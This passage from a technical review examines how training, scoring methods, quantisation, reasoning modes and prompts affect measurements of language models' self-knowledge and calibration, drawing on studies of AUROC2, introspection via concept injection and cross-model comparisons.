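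Comparisons within a family are more informative than comparisons across the industry, because models in the same family share so much of their training that fewer explanations remain for any difference. If OpenAI's models do better in the Second Chance Game because of their alignment training, then their base models should do worse on a version of the game adapted for them, and other companies' base models should improve when they get similar training. If the pretraining data are responsible, OpenAI's base models should already have the advantage. Outsiders cannot run this test on GPT-4o, but they can run it on open models, ideally with a crossed design that applies several kinds of alignment training to each of several base models.

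The observational work so far is probably most useful as a list of specific changes to explain. For example, from version 4.1 to 4.5, Claude Opus became less confident in the mistakes it still made, but this confidence hardly changed from 4.5 to 4.7. Anthropic could compare the training recipes for these versions, pick out the differences most likely to be responsible, and retrain a smaller model with and without each one.

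## Differences that come from the test and not from the model

Tests of self-knowledge can easily produce false differences between models, and only real differences are worth tracing to a training cause. The failure to read GPT-oss-120B's confidence ratings was easy to spot because most of the ratings were missing from the data. Problems are harder to notice when every answer has a mark and a confidence score.

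### A scorer that penalised long answers

Cacioli ran into such a problem in the study of four open models whose trivia results appear above. The study also used 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, which brought the total to 8,000. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks each token), which made 224,000 trials. Confidence was the average log probability of the tokens in the answer. A program marked an answer correct if it matched an entry in a list of accepted answers exactly or almost letter for letter. If the list contained only "Canberra", the program would mark the reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra" wrong.

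Human raters then checked 1,200 answers. The program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because some models put the answer inside a sentence much more often than others. Cacioli added a rule that accepts any reply containing a listed answer, which raised the program's agreement with the human raters from 0.76 to 0.86, and then recalculated the results. The results for the trivia questions changed as follows.

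| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Normalised information before | Normalised information after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 43% | 48% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 43% | 56% | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54% | 58% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60% | 63% | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Before the correction, a less accurate model always had more informative confidence. After the correction, Mistral fell from first to third of the four models, and the rank correlation between accuracy and information went from −1 to −0.8 on the trivia questions and to 0 on Natural Questions. With four models, a rank correlation of −0.8 or lower comes up by chance one time in six, so the corrected results give little reason to look for a training stage that adds knowledge at the expense of self-knowledge.

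Bad marking made Mistral's confidence look more informative, which can happen when marking errors are related to confidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that such errors can raise or lower the area under the curve, while errors unrelated to confidence only add noise and, at worst, pull it towards 0.5.

For example, suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and is confident in its short answers and doubtful about its long ones. If half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones are long, its confidence doesn't distinguish right from wrong, and its AUROC2 is 0.5. If the scorer marks 15 of the 30 long right answers wrong, AUROC2 rises to 0.65. If it marks all 30 wrong, AUROC2 rises to 0.86. Two models without any self-knowledge could therefore differ by 0.21 because the scorer marked more of one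 model's long right answers wrong. That is about as much as Anthropic's models and Gemma differed in Cacioli's larger sample, although that sample used multiple-choice questions, which avoid this problem. Scoring errors of this kind probably raised Mistral's AUROC2, which fell from 0.86 to 0.79 after the correction.

Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of marking answers and eight ways of computing confidence. When answers were marked by word overlap with a reference answer, counting the tokens in an answer did about as well as proper measures of confidence. When a language model did the marking, token counts came last. Language models' marks were also the closest to those of human annotators, so Santilli and colleagues recommend marking with a language model after checking its marks against human ones. They warn against using the same model to mark the answers and compute the confidence,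 because the errors in the two may be related.

This bias is especially likely to affect experiments on alignment training, because that training often changes how long a model's answers are. Fine-tuning a model on full-sentence answers could lower its measured accuracy and raise its AUROC2 without changing what it knows about the world or itself.

Running more trials does not remove scoring bias. The corrected estimate for Mistral has a 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.23, far below the earlier estimate of 0.33. Some bias remains even with the new scorer. In a check of 630 answers from seven models, 18% of those it still rejected were correct, and this share varied between models by a factor of up to 2.4. Cacioli therefore advises against reading much into close rankings, but still describes Gemma as the least informative model on both question sets, although the corrected figure for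 Natural Questions is lower for Mistral (0.085) than for Gemma (0.108).

The larger differences look more reliable. Keeping only the most confident half of the answers raises accuracy on the trivia questions by 26 points for the Llama base model and by 17 for Gemma. For all four models, confidence was least informative on science and technology questions.

### Why meta-d′ does not suit open questions

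An earlier version of Cacioli's paper also used an unsuitable measure, meta-d′/d′, which requires a choice between two options. An open question offers no such choice, since the model always produces some answer. To calculate the ratio anyway, one has to treat "correct" and "wrong" as the two options and the confidence level as the rating. But then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so the ratio is close to 1 for every model, however good its self-knowledge. The small differences that remain mostly reflect whether confidence varies more among the right answers or among the wrong ones. Cacioli found a rank correlation of 0.95 between the ratio and a measure of that difference.

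This objection does not apply to two-way choices, where Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, found that no alternative clearly outperforms the ratio. But according to *Measuring metacognitive performance*, the ratio still depends somewhat on accuracy, and it gives quite different results when the same people take a test twice with the usual number of trials. AUROC2 also changes with accuracy (*The future of metacognition research*). If a training change affects accuracy, a change in any one of these measures is hard to interpret by itself.

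### A sense of difficulty that all models share

Even when answers are marked without error, a model can get a high AUROC2 by recognising hard questions, without knowing anything about itself. Obscure questions are hard for every model. A model that recognises them will be less confident when it is likely to be wrong, but its confidence will predict other models' mistakes just as well. Training that raises AUROC2 may therefore have taught the model about questions rather than about itself. Ackerman adjusted for visible features such as length and subject, but comparing several models can also account for cues that nobody thought to list.

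Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, made this comparison with 20 models from seven developers. Their six question sets cover general knowledge, academic subjects, contracts, competition mathematics (two sets) and scientific programming. Before each question, they asked the model to say yes or no to whether it could answer correctly without extra help, such as the passage containing the answer. On every set except the contracts, they also asked models that had succeeded with the help whether they could have done so without it.

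Moran and Whiting first tested whether the models rank questions in the same order of difficulty. An ordinary correlation between the models' answers can be misleading. Suppose one model answers yes to 80 of 100 questions and another to 40, all among those 80. The two could be using the same ranking with different cut-offs, yet their answers correlate at only 0.41. Moran and Whiting instead used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each yes or no comes from applying a cut-off to an underlying continuous judgement. It estimates the correlation between those judgements, which is 1 in this example.

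In a factor analysis, a single common scale accounted for 55% of the variation on the general knowledge questions and 48% on the academic ones. A single scale fit the contract questions less well, since the first two factors accounted for almost equal shares of the variation (36% and 31%). The method's assumptions failed on mathematics and programming, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

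A common scale would not rule out some individual self-knowledge on top of it. To look for this, Moran and Whiting took every pair of models, A and B, and calculated a rank correlation across questions between

confidence of A − confidence of B and correctness of A − correctness of B.

If two models, A and B, know their own strengths, A should tend to do better than B on questions where A's confidence judgement is yes and B's is no. Correlating the difference in their judgements with the difference in their results cancels out any sense of difficulty they share. The average correlation was only 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for the harder mathematics set. For comparison, the questions were shuffled separately for each model, with each result still paired with its confidence judgement. This preserves each model's own calibration but stops the shared part from cancelling. The correlation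 was then clearly higher on every set except the easier mathematics one, which suggests that most of what the models know about their own results is common to all of them.

The remaining correlation could come from differences in overall ability. A weak, cautious model and a strong, confident one will do well as a pair even if neither can judge individual questions. When Moran and Whiting kept only pairs with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every set except the same mathematics set.

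They also asked one or two models per question set for the same judgement 20 times and compared the share of yes answers with the average judgement of all the models. The average predicted the individual model's results better in six of seven cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the area under the curve was 0.75 for the average and 0.62 for the model's own share of yes answers. Part of this advantage may come from averaging, which cancels the quirks of individual models.

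Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition* describes an earlier experiment that tried to reproduce the judgements of 19 models with one small model, Mistral-7B. The researchers added a vector to Mistral-7B's internal activity that made it more or less likely to answer yes. By changing only the strength of this vector, they could match any of the 19 models on roughly 80% of questions. This fits the idea that the models judge on one scale but have different cut-offs for answering yes, although a model that nearly always answers yes would be easy to match anyway.

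### What would overturn this result

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by training models to predict correctness. Given only the question, Llama3-70B predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. When the models could also read Llama's answers, Qwen judged them more accurately than Llama did, apparently because Qwen knew more of the right answers.

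But tests like this can miss self-knowledge, because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly from its internal activity at the end of the question. They then tried to predict the same model's correctness from another model's activity. Over all questions, a model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, and on the rest the model's own activity was the better predictor in all nine comparisons. The advantage was small. On trivia, for example, the area under the curve for Gemma-2-9B was about 0.53 instead of 0.50. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

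Moran and Whiting studied what models report, so both results can be true. Models may have a little individual information about their factual knowledge that their reports don't reflect. Overturning Moran and Whiting's conclusion would require finding models of equal accuracy whose stated confidence follows their own results on the questions where they disagree. A finer measure might reveal this, since a yes or no answer doesn't distinguish 55% confidence from 95%. Another useful test would be to ask a model how confident it is in an answer it has just given, because Moran and Whiting asked only whether it could do without the extra help.

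### Working out the answer first

The exception in Moran and Whiting's data was a set of competition problems they call MathBench, where confidence still predicted which of two equally accurate models would do better. They read the replies and found that reasoning models had often solved the problem before answering whether they could. To measure how common this was, they wrote a program that flags a reply if it has at least three of five signs of a worked solution, such as mathematical notation, numbered steps or a length above 120 words. It flagged replies from reasoning models far more often than replies from the others.

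The correlation appeared mainly in pairs of one reasoning and one non-reasoning model, where its median was 0.129. It was not significant between two reasoning models or two non-reasoning models. Moran and Whiting conclude that the reasoning models were computing answers and had no special insight into their abilities. This is plausible, though if two reasoning models both solve nearly everything, there is little to predict.

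If a model attempts a problem before reporting its confidence, whether an accurate report counts as self-knowledge is partly a matter of definition. But the accuracy has a different explanation than it would if the model had judged without working. Reasoning training may have taught the model to attempt problems when asked about them, which would improve its confidence reports on problems it can check by working through them, but perhaps not on obscure facts. The difference also matters in practice, because a forecast that takes as much computation as the answer doesn't help in deciding whether to attempt the question. A comparison between a base model and its reasoning-trained descendant can't separate these explanations unless both models have to judge without working.

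An experimenter can tell a model not to solve the problem. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models given this instruction rated the difficulty of graduate economics exam tasks from 1 to 10. They recognised the very hardest tasks, but otherwise their ratings barely tracked their own success. But an experimenter can't be sure that a model follows such an instruction. Allowing only a one-word reply is more reliable, although the model may still do some of the work internally.

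### Comparing a model with its near-twins

Internal work of this kind could also give a model real self-knowledge. A model that can run part of its own computation may have information about itself that an outside observer lacks, which researchers call privileged access. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Looking Inward* by asking models about their behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as what the second character of their response to a certain prompt would be. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

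First, the researchers record how model M1 responds to many prompts and fine-tune M1 to predict these responses. Next, they fine-tune a different model, M2, on the same kind of facts about M1. Finally, both models predict M1's responses on new types of task. Since M2 was trained on the same facts about M1, if M1 still predicts more accurately, it may be using information that was not in the training data.

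| Model being predicted | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Since each model beats the other at predicting itself, general ability cannot explain the advantage. The advantage has limits, though. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored only 32.6%, about as good as always guessing the most common response. The trained models could not predict properties of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would give in when a user questioned its answer (74.5%, against 76.5% for GPT-4o).

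Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Llama and GPT-4o differ too much for a fair comparison. Suppose accuracy at predicting a model depends only on how similar the predictor is to it, by the rule

accuracy = 0.30 + 0.20 × similarity.

A model has a similarity of 1 to itself, so it reaches 0.50. An unrelated model with a similarity of 0.2 reaches 0.34. The gap of 16 points is about the size Binder and colleagues found for Llama, but neither model in this example has privileged access. A near-twin with a similarity of 0.95 would reach 0.49, so the model would have to beat it by clearly more than one point to leave anything for privileged access to explain. Similarity is the right control because any outsider also has different habits from the model, and the only way to separate the effect of those habits from the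 effect of being an outsider is to make the habits as alike as possible.

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including OLMo models that differ only in their random seed. They compared the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, one grammatical and one not, with its reply when asked which is better English. If models have privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's replies should match those probabilities better than they match a very similar model's. They matched no better than the similarity between the models would predict. Questions about which of two words should come next gave the same result, even after random strings of words, where there is no right answer to make the models agree.

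This is good evidence against privileged access in untrained reports about language, but it doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models had special training and a different task. A model's replies never correlated above 0.25 even with its own probabilities, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. The control can also be too strict, because a perfect copy would do as well as the original even if both relied on their internal states. Near-twins are therefore informative only where they behave differently. Song and colleagues partly allowed for this by keeping only the 294 of 1,048 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of models disagreed.

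One result from Binder and colleagues partly answers the objection. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed its behaviour on other prompts. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. The old and new versions are closely related, so this difference is harder to explain by similarity. Training the old version to predict the new one would have been a stronger test.

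Later studies disagree, partly because they use different controls. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help to predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families do. This comparison does not control for how similar the explaining model is to the model it explains. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also reports an advantage for self-explanation, and that models tend to explain another model better the more similar the two are. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), by contrast, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B predicted each other as accurately as they predicted themselves after training. This is stronger evidence against privileged access, since similarity should have favoured self-prediction. Lindsey thinks that models do model themselves better because they share their own learned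 concepts, but that this does not require any awareness of their own processing.

### Checks for a training experiment

Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes one copy of a model on examples that admit ignorance and another on ordinary examples. The first copy scores 0.79 on AUROC2 and the second scores 0.75. The experimenter should make the following checks before calling this a change in self-knowledge.

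1. Have people mark a sample of answers from both arms without knowing which arm they came from, and compare how many correct answers the scorer missed. With 300 correct answers per arm and a miss rate of around 10%, this can detect a difference of about five points but not of one or two. Count the missing confidence ratings in each arm too.

2. Compare accuracy. If it differs, repeat the test on questions chosen so that both arms have about the same accuracy, and use more than one measure of self-knowledge.

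3. Use each arm's confidence to predict the other arm's results. If the new arm's confidence predicts the old arm's mistakes as well as its own, training has probably improved its sense of difficulty in general. That may be just as useful to someone deciding which answers to check, but it calls for a different explanation. The two arms share a base model, so they are the near-twins that Song and colleagues recommend. The questions that only one arm gets right are the most informative, and there need to be enough of them. A difficulty score based on other models, such as the share that fail each question, is a useful addition, although *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) notes that it depends on which models one includes.

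4. Give both arms the same limit on reasoning, and test them with and without it. The prompt format and the precision of the weights should also be the same.

5. In concept injection experiments, add trials in which only the prompt pushes the model towards the concept. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that four open models often mistook such prompts for injections, even with instructions to tell the two apart. A higher detection rate after training could therefore mean that the model has become more sensitive to anything unusual, including unusual text.

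## Differences that come from how a model is released

Some differences between released models may not come from training. Developers choose different weight precisions, system prompts, temperatures and reasoning limits, and these choices can change how much self-knowledge a model appears to have.

Release conditions are easier to study than training choices. A researcher can take one set of weights, change one condition, ask both versions the same questions and compare their answers to each one. The model's size, training data and developer are the same in both versions, so they cannot confound the result.

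Comparing question by question also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a model declines 400 of 1,000 questions under one system prompt and 430 under another. If each prompt is tested on different questions, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six. If both are tested on the same questions, a researcher can use McNemar's test, which counts only the questions where the model's decision changed. If the model declined 60 questions only under the second prompt and 30 only under the first, chance would produce a split this uneven about once in 500 times. For AUROC2, a researcher can instead resample the questions many times, keeping the two versions' answers to each question together, and measure how much the difference varies. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so running one condition twice also helps to show how much the results vary by chance.

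Cacioli's trivia study includes an experiment of this kind, in which four models answered every question at several temperatures. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, normalised metacognitive information varied by less than 0.03 for three of the models. It varied by 0.10 for the Llama-3-8B base model, whose confidence became more informative as its accuracy fell. At a temperature of 1.0, this base model scored 0.30 and its aligned version scored 0.26. The reported ranges imply that the base model scored only about 0.20 at a lower temperature, while the aligned version never fell below about 0.25. Alignment training therefore seems to have harmed this model's self-knowledge when measured at a temperature of 1.0, but to have helped it when measured at the lower temperature.

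### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Developers often store a model's weights in 16 bits each. Quantisation rounds them to fewer bits. At 4 bits, for example, each weight can take only 16 values before scaling. Khan, L and Misri (2026, *Bits or permutations?*) simulated quantisation on two small Qwen3 models. They tested the models on 1,200 multiple-choice questions and used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence.

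| Model | Bits | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 49% | 68% | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6 | 51% | 68% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | 35% | 68% | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 67% | 91% | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6 | 68% | 93% | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 62% | 90% | 0.28 | 0.75 |

Rounding to 6 bits made almost no difference. At 4 bits the smaller model's accuracy fell by 14 points, but its confidence did not fall. It had developed a strong preference for certain letters, regardless of which answers they labelled. When Khan and colleagues showed it each question with the options in four different orders and averaged the probabilities, its calibration error fell from 0.33 to 0.09. They used the simplest rounding method, and better ones do less damage at 4 bits.

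Results for larger models are mixed. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared full-precision and 4-bit versions of eight models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on nine datasets. Depending on the method, quantisation increased calibration error in 58–67% of model-dataset combinations, not far from the 50% expected if it raised and lowered the error equally often. Accuracy fell more consistently, in 76–85% of combinations. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that 4-bit models were usually slightly less confident, with a few larger drops, such as 13% for LLaMA-2-7B on one dataset.

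Quantisation can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns two options probabilities of 51% and 49% before quantisation and 95% and 5% afterwards. The model still gives the same answer, but a system that refers doubtful answers to a person would no longer refer it. Some quantisation methods use sample texts to decide how to round. With one common method, switching the samples from Wikipedia to general web text raised the share of combinations with worse calibration from 58% to 65%. Knowing that a model is a "4-bit version" is therefore not enough to reproduce a developer's setup.

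*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) claims that quantisation changes the subjects in which a model monitors its own knowledge well. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits per weight and again at fewer than 6.

| Subject | meta-d′/d′, under 6 bits | meta-d′/d′, 16 bits | AUROC2, under 6 bits | AUROC2, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
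| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.619 | 0.643 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.710 | 0.680 |

The claim that quantisation changes the pattern does not hold up. Judged by meta-d′/d′, arts went from the worst subject to the best, and the rank correlation between the two formats was 0. But Cacioli has since rejected this ratio for open questions, which include trivia, and the study itself shows signs of the problem. In the smaller format, d′ ranks the four subjects in the same order as AUROC2, which suggests that it measured how informative the confidence was and not how well the model could answer. Some of the d′ values are also below 0.5, and dividing by such small numbers magnifies noise. On a different set of trivia questions in the same smaller format, science had the lowest ratio (0.79), but here it has the highest.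 A new set of questions can therefore reorder the subjects as much as a change of format.

The AUROC2 result is sounder. The order of the subjects was the same in both formats, and the average barely changed (0.657 and 0.666). Four subjects would match in order by chance one time in 24, but this model's normalised information in the larger trivia study, which used different questions, gives the same order. Cacioli made the comparison after a training experiment failed. The training had targeted science because its ratio was low in the smaller format, but the trained models were tested at 16 bits, where the ratio for science was high. Cacioli blames this mismatch for the failure. However, AUROC2 was lowest for science in both formats, so science was the right target by the better measure.

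### Switching reasoning on and off

Some models can either write out long reasoning before an answer or skip it, using the same weights. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six question sets. The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. But five of the six were trained differently from their counterparts. The exception was Qwen3-32B, whose counterpart was the same model made to skip its long reasoning by starting its reply with an empty reasoning block.

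Yoon and colleagues report that Qwen3's calibration was much better with its reasoning mode on, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because their figures for Qwen3 with reasoning are identical to those for another model, QwQ, on all six question sets. This looks like a copying error. Even with the reasoning mode off, they told the models to work through both the answer and their confidence step by step. The experiment therefore compares long, self-correcting reasoning with ordinary reasoning, not with an immediate answer.

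Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health, and found that larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. Calibration might improve with some reasoning and worsen with too much, or the effect might depend on the task. Testing several reasoning budgets on Yoon and colleagues' questions could distinguish these explanations.

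An experiment on a different behaviour shows why it matters to keep the weights the same. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) rates models on a conversational quality it calls "warm restraint". Reasoning models scored 1.9 to 2.7 points lower than separately trained chat models. But switching reasoning on in 11 models without changing their weights did not significantly lower any model's score. The average effect was +0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero, so the large gaps came from other differences between the models.

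Even when the weights are identical, researchers comparing a model with reasoning on and off may overlook problems such as replies lost to a token limit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, measured how often models hedge in forum discussions. They ran Qwen3-8B on the same posts with reasoning on and off, and compared the results using McNemar's test. With reasoning on, 16–33% of the runs produced no reply, probably because the model used up its 300 tokens on reasoning. They excluded these runs, and checked that counting them as containing no hedging did not change their main conclusion. In a test of self-knowledge, the hardest questions would probably have the most missing replies, so excluding them would limit the result to questions the model can finish quickly.

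Turning the reasoning mode off may also fail to stop a model from writing out reasoning before it answers. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) investigates whether this happens in models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A simple check is to compare the length and content of the replies in both modes.

### Unwilling or unable

A model may also do badly on a test of self-knowledge because its developer has trained it not to talk about itself. Lindsey compared Claude production models with unreleased "helpful-only" variants. Each variant has the same base model as its production counterpart, but its alignment training aims to minimise refusals and puts less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. The final weights differ, so this compares training rather than ways of deploying the same weights. Still, it shows how the developer's choice of which version to release can affect what outsiders conclude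 about a base model.

In 100 control trials with no injected concept, the production models never reported one. Some helpful-only variants often did, which cancelled out many of their correct reports. But the helpful-only variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 reported an injected concept significantly more often when there was one than when there wasn't. The production versions of Opus 4 and 4.1 still had the best overall scores. Training models not to refuse therefore reveals some ability in certain models but does not reliably improve their scores.

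Subtracting false alarms from correct detections does not fully correct for a model's reluctance to report injections. Suppose two models have the same ability to detect injections, with a d′ of 1, but different thresholds for reporting them. The cautious one raises a false alarm in 0.1% of control trials and reports 1.8% of injections, for a score of about 2 percentage points. The other raises a false alarm in 16% of control trials and reports 50% of injections, for a score of 34. A model that scores close to zero with no false alarms may therefore still have considerable ability. If a model has many false alarms and still scores zero, reluctance is an unlikely explanation.

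Models differ widely in how often they deny having inner states. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model chose a writing prompt for its own enjoyment, responded to it, then described and rated the experience. Models in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family denied having preferences or experiences in 82–95% of conversations, both at the start and at the end. Meta's Llama models almost never did. GPT-5.1 denied them in 5% of conversations at the start and 85% at the end, so the same weights can give very different results depending on the question.

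DeTure attributes the denials to deliberate training because they cluster by company. This is plausible, but DeTure did not vary the training, and a company's models may also share pretraining text that describes AI systems. The study also can't show whether a denial is accurate, since nobody knows what, if anything, a model experiences. DeTure argues that models trained to deny their inner states may become less honest about themselves in general, but leaves testing this to future work. A model that denies having preferences might, however, still give accurate confidence ratings for its trivia answers.

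Researchers can separate unwillingness from inability by using measures that do not depend on the model agreeing to make a claim about itself.

| Measure | Sign of ability in a reluctant model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | It rises after an injection, even if the reply is still "no" | Token probabilities |
| Choosing the injected concept from a list | The model chooses correctly more often than chance | Replies, and a way to inject concepts |
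| Activity in the middle layers | A signal appears there and fades before the output | Weights |
| Delegating questions to a teammate | The model delegates the questions it would get wrong | Replies |

A second test in Lindsey's study shows why easier questions are useful. While injecting a concept, Lindsey asked each model what word it was thinking about as it read an unrelated sentence, and separately asked it to copy the sentence. All the production models did both far more often than chance, including those that were poor at detecting injections. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because an injected concept could simply make a model more likely to say the word. A later section describes an experiment that suppressed refusal directly in a Gemma model.

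### What a prompt can reveal or hide

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used the first three of these measures on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, stopped the injection, and then asked whether the model could detect one. When they gave the model no further explanation, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document that explained how a model might have access to its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

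Even with the document, the model's most likely reply was "no". But when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues translated the activity of earlier layers into word probabilities, the probability of "yes" rose to nearly 100% a few layers before the output, then fell sharply. An experimenter who read only the replies would have underestimated what the model could detect. The drop looks like suppression, but the study tested only instruction-tuned models, so alignment training may not be the cause.

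Two results suggest that the document did more than make the model more willing to say "yes" to anything. False alarms rose by only 0.6 points, and the model also became better at picking the injected concept from a list of nine. The information its choices gave about the concept rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of a possible 3.17. However, injections also changed the answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 points, so part of the effect may be general uncertainty.

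Across 24 combinations of question wording and background document, accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 84%. The highest accuracy came from a vague question and meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. Accuracy below 50% means that the injection still affected the model's answers, but made "yes" less likely instead of more likely. Qwen-32B scored 50% without the document and 70% with it. Which model appeared better at detecting its internal states therefore depended on whether the prompt included the document.

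A system prompt could have a similar effect, since it is also text that the model reads before the question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test any developer's own system prompt, and they measured the detection of injections, not calibration. A researcher could easily repeat the experiment with confidence ratings by giving an open model several companies' published system prompts, asking the same questions each time and comparing AUROC2.

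### What outsiders cannot vary or see

Outsiders can run such experiments on closed models only where the developer lets them change the condition being tested. Developers sometimes let users turn reasoning on or off. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 with reasoning on and off, and found that they overlooked impossible statistics in both modes when judging sources. Researchers could use the same switch to study calibration, but they would have to trust the developer that nothing else changes with it.

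Researchers who can use a model only through an API or a chat application usually can't choose the precision of its weights, and a chat application may add a system prompt that they never see. If the developer also hides token probabilities, they have to rely on the confidence the model states in words. Cacioli cites work by Dai in which more than 78% of stated ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. So many ties can pull AUROC2 towards 0.5, which makes the model look less self-aware than it would if researchers could use its token probabilities. Without those probabilities, researchers also can't run the most direct test for reluctance.

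Developers can also update a model without changing its name. If a researcher tests one condition in March and another in April, the effect of an update in between will look like the effect of the condition. Alternating the conditions from question to question avoids this, and repeating a fixed set of questions throughout the study can show when the model has changed. To make the results comparable with a paper from the previous year, the developer still has to keep the old version available, with the same precision and settings.

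When a developer releases only the final checkpoint, outsiders can't tell whether a model that can't report an injected concept lost the ability during alignment training or never had it. Lindsey could investigate this because Anthropic had the base models and the helpful-only variants, but nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison.

Zhang and colleagues recommend describing a model by its base model, alignment recipe and runtime settings as well as its family. For research on self-knowledge, the most useful disclosures would be the system prompt, the precision and method of quantisation, the default temperature and reasoning limit, and a version identifier that changes whenever the weights or any of these settings change. With access to token probabilities and earlier checkpoints, outsiders could run most of the missing experiments.

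Developers may be unwilling to give that much access, but they could run the paired tests internally and publish the results. They could, for example, report AUROC2 on a public set of questions for the same weights at full and reduced precision, with and without the system prompt. This would show how much of a gap between two companies' models could come from how the models are released, without revealing how either company trained them.

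## Isolating the effect of scale

People often credit size when one model has better self-knowledge than another. But "larger models know themselves better" can be a claim about the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the amount of computation, which for standard architectures is roughly

computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Doubling a model's parameters doubles the training computation if the amount of training text stays the same, but leaves it unchanged if the developer also halves the text. These two changes may affect self-knowledge differently.

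Comparing the small and large members of a model family seldom isolates the effect of scale, because developers often train small models to imitate large ones (distillation). Meta, for example, made the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 by cutting down an 8-billion-parameter model and training the result to match the output of larger models. If either version differs from the 8-billion-parameter model in self-knowledge, the cause could be the training method, the size, or both.

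### One developer, four sizes

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), is an influential early source for the claim. It compares base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, each pretrained on 850 billion tokens. From the smallest model to the largest, training computation therefore rose 65-fold, while tokens per parameter fell from about 1,060 to 16. The comparison shows the effect of adding parameters without adding text.

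Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with model size in almost all cases, as long as the options were labeled with letters. They also asked each model for the probability that an answer it had just given was correct. Keeping only the answers rated above 50% raised accuracy, and raised it more for larger models.

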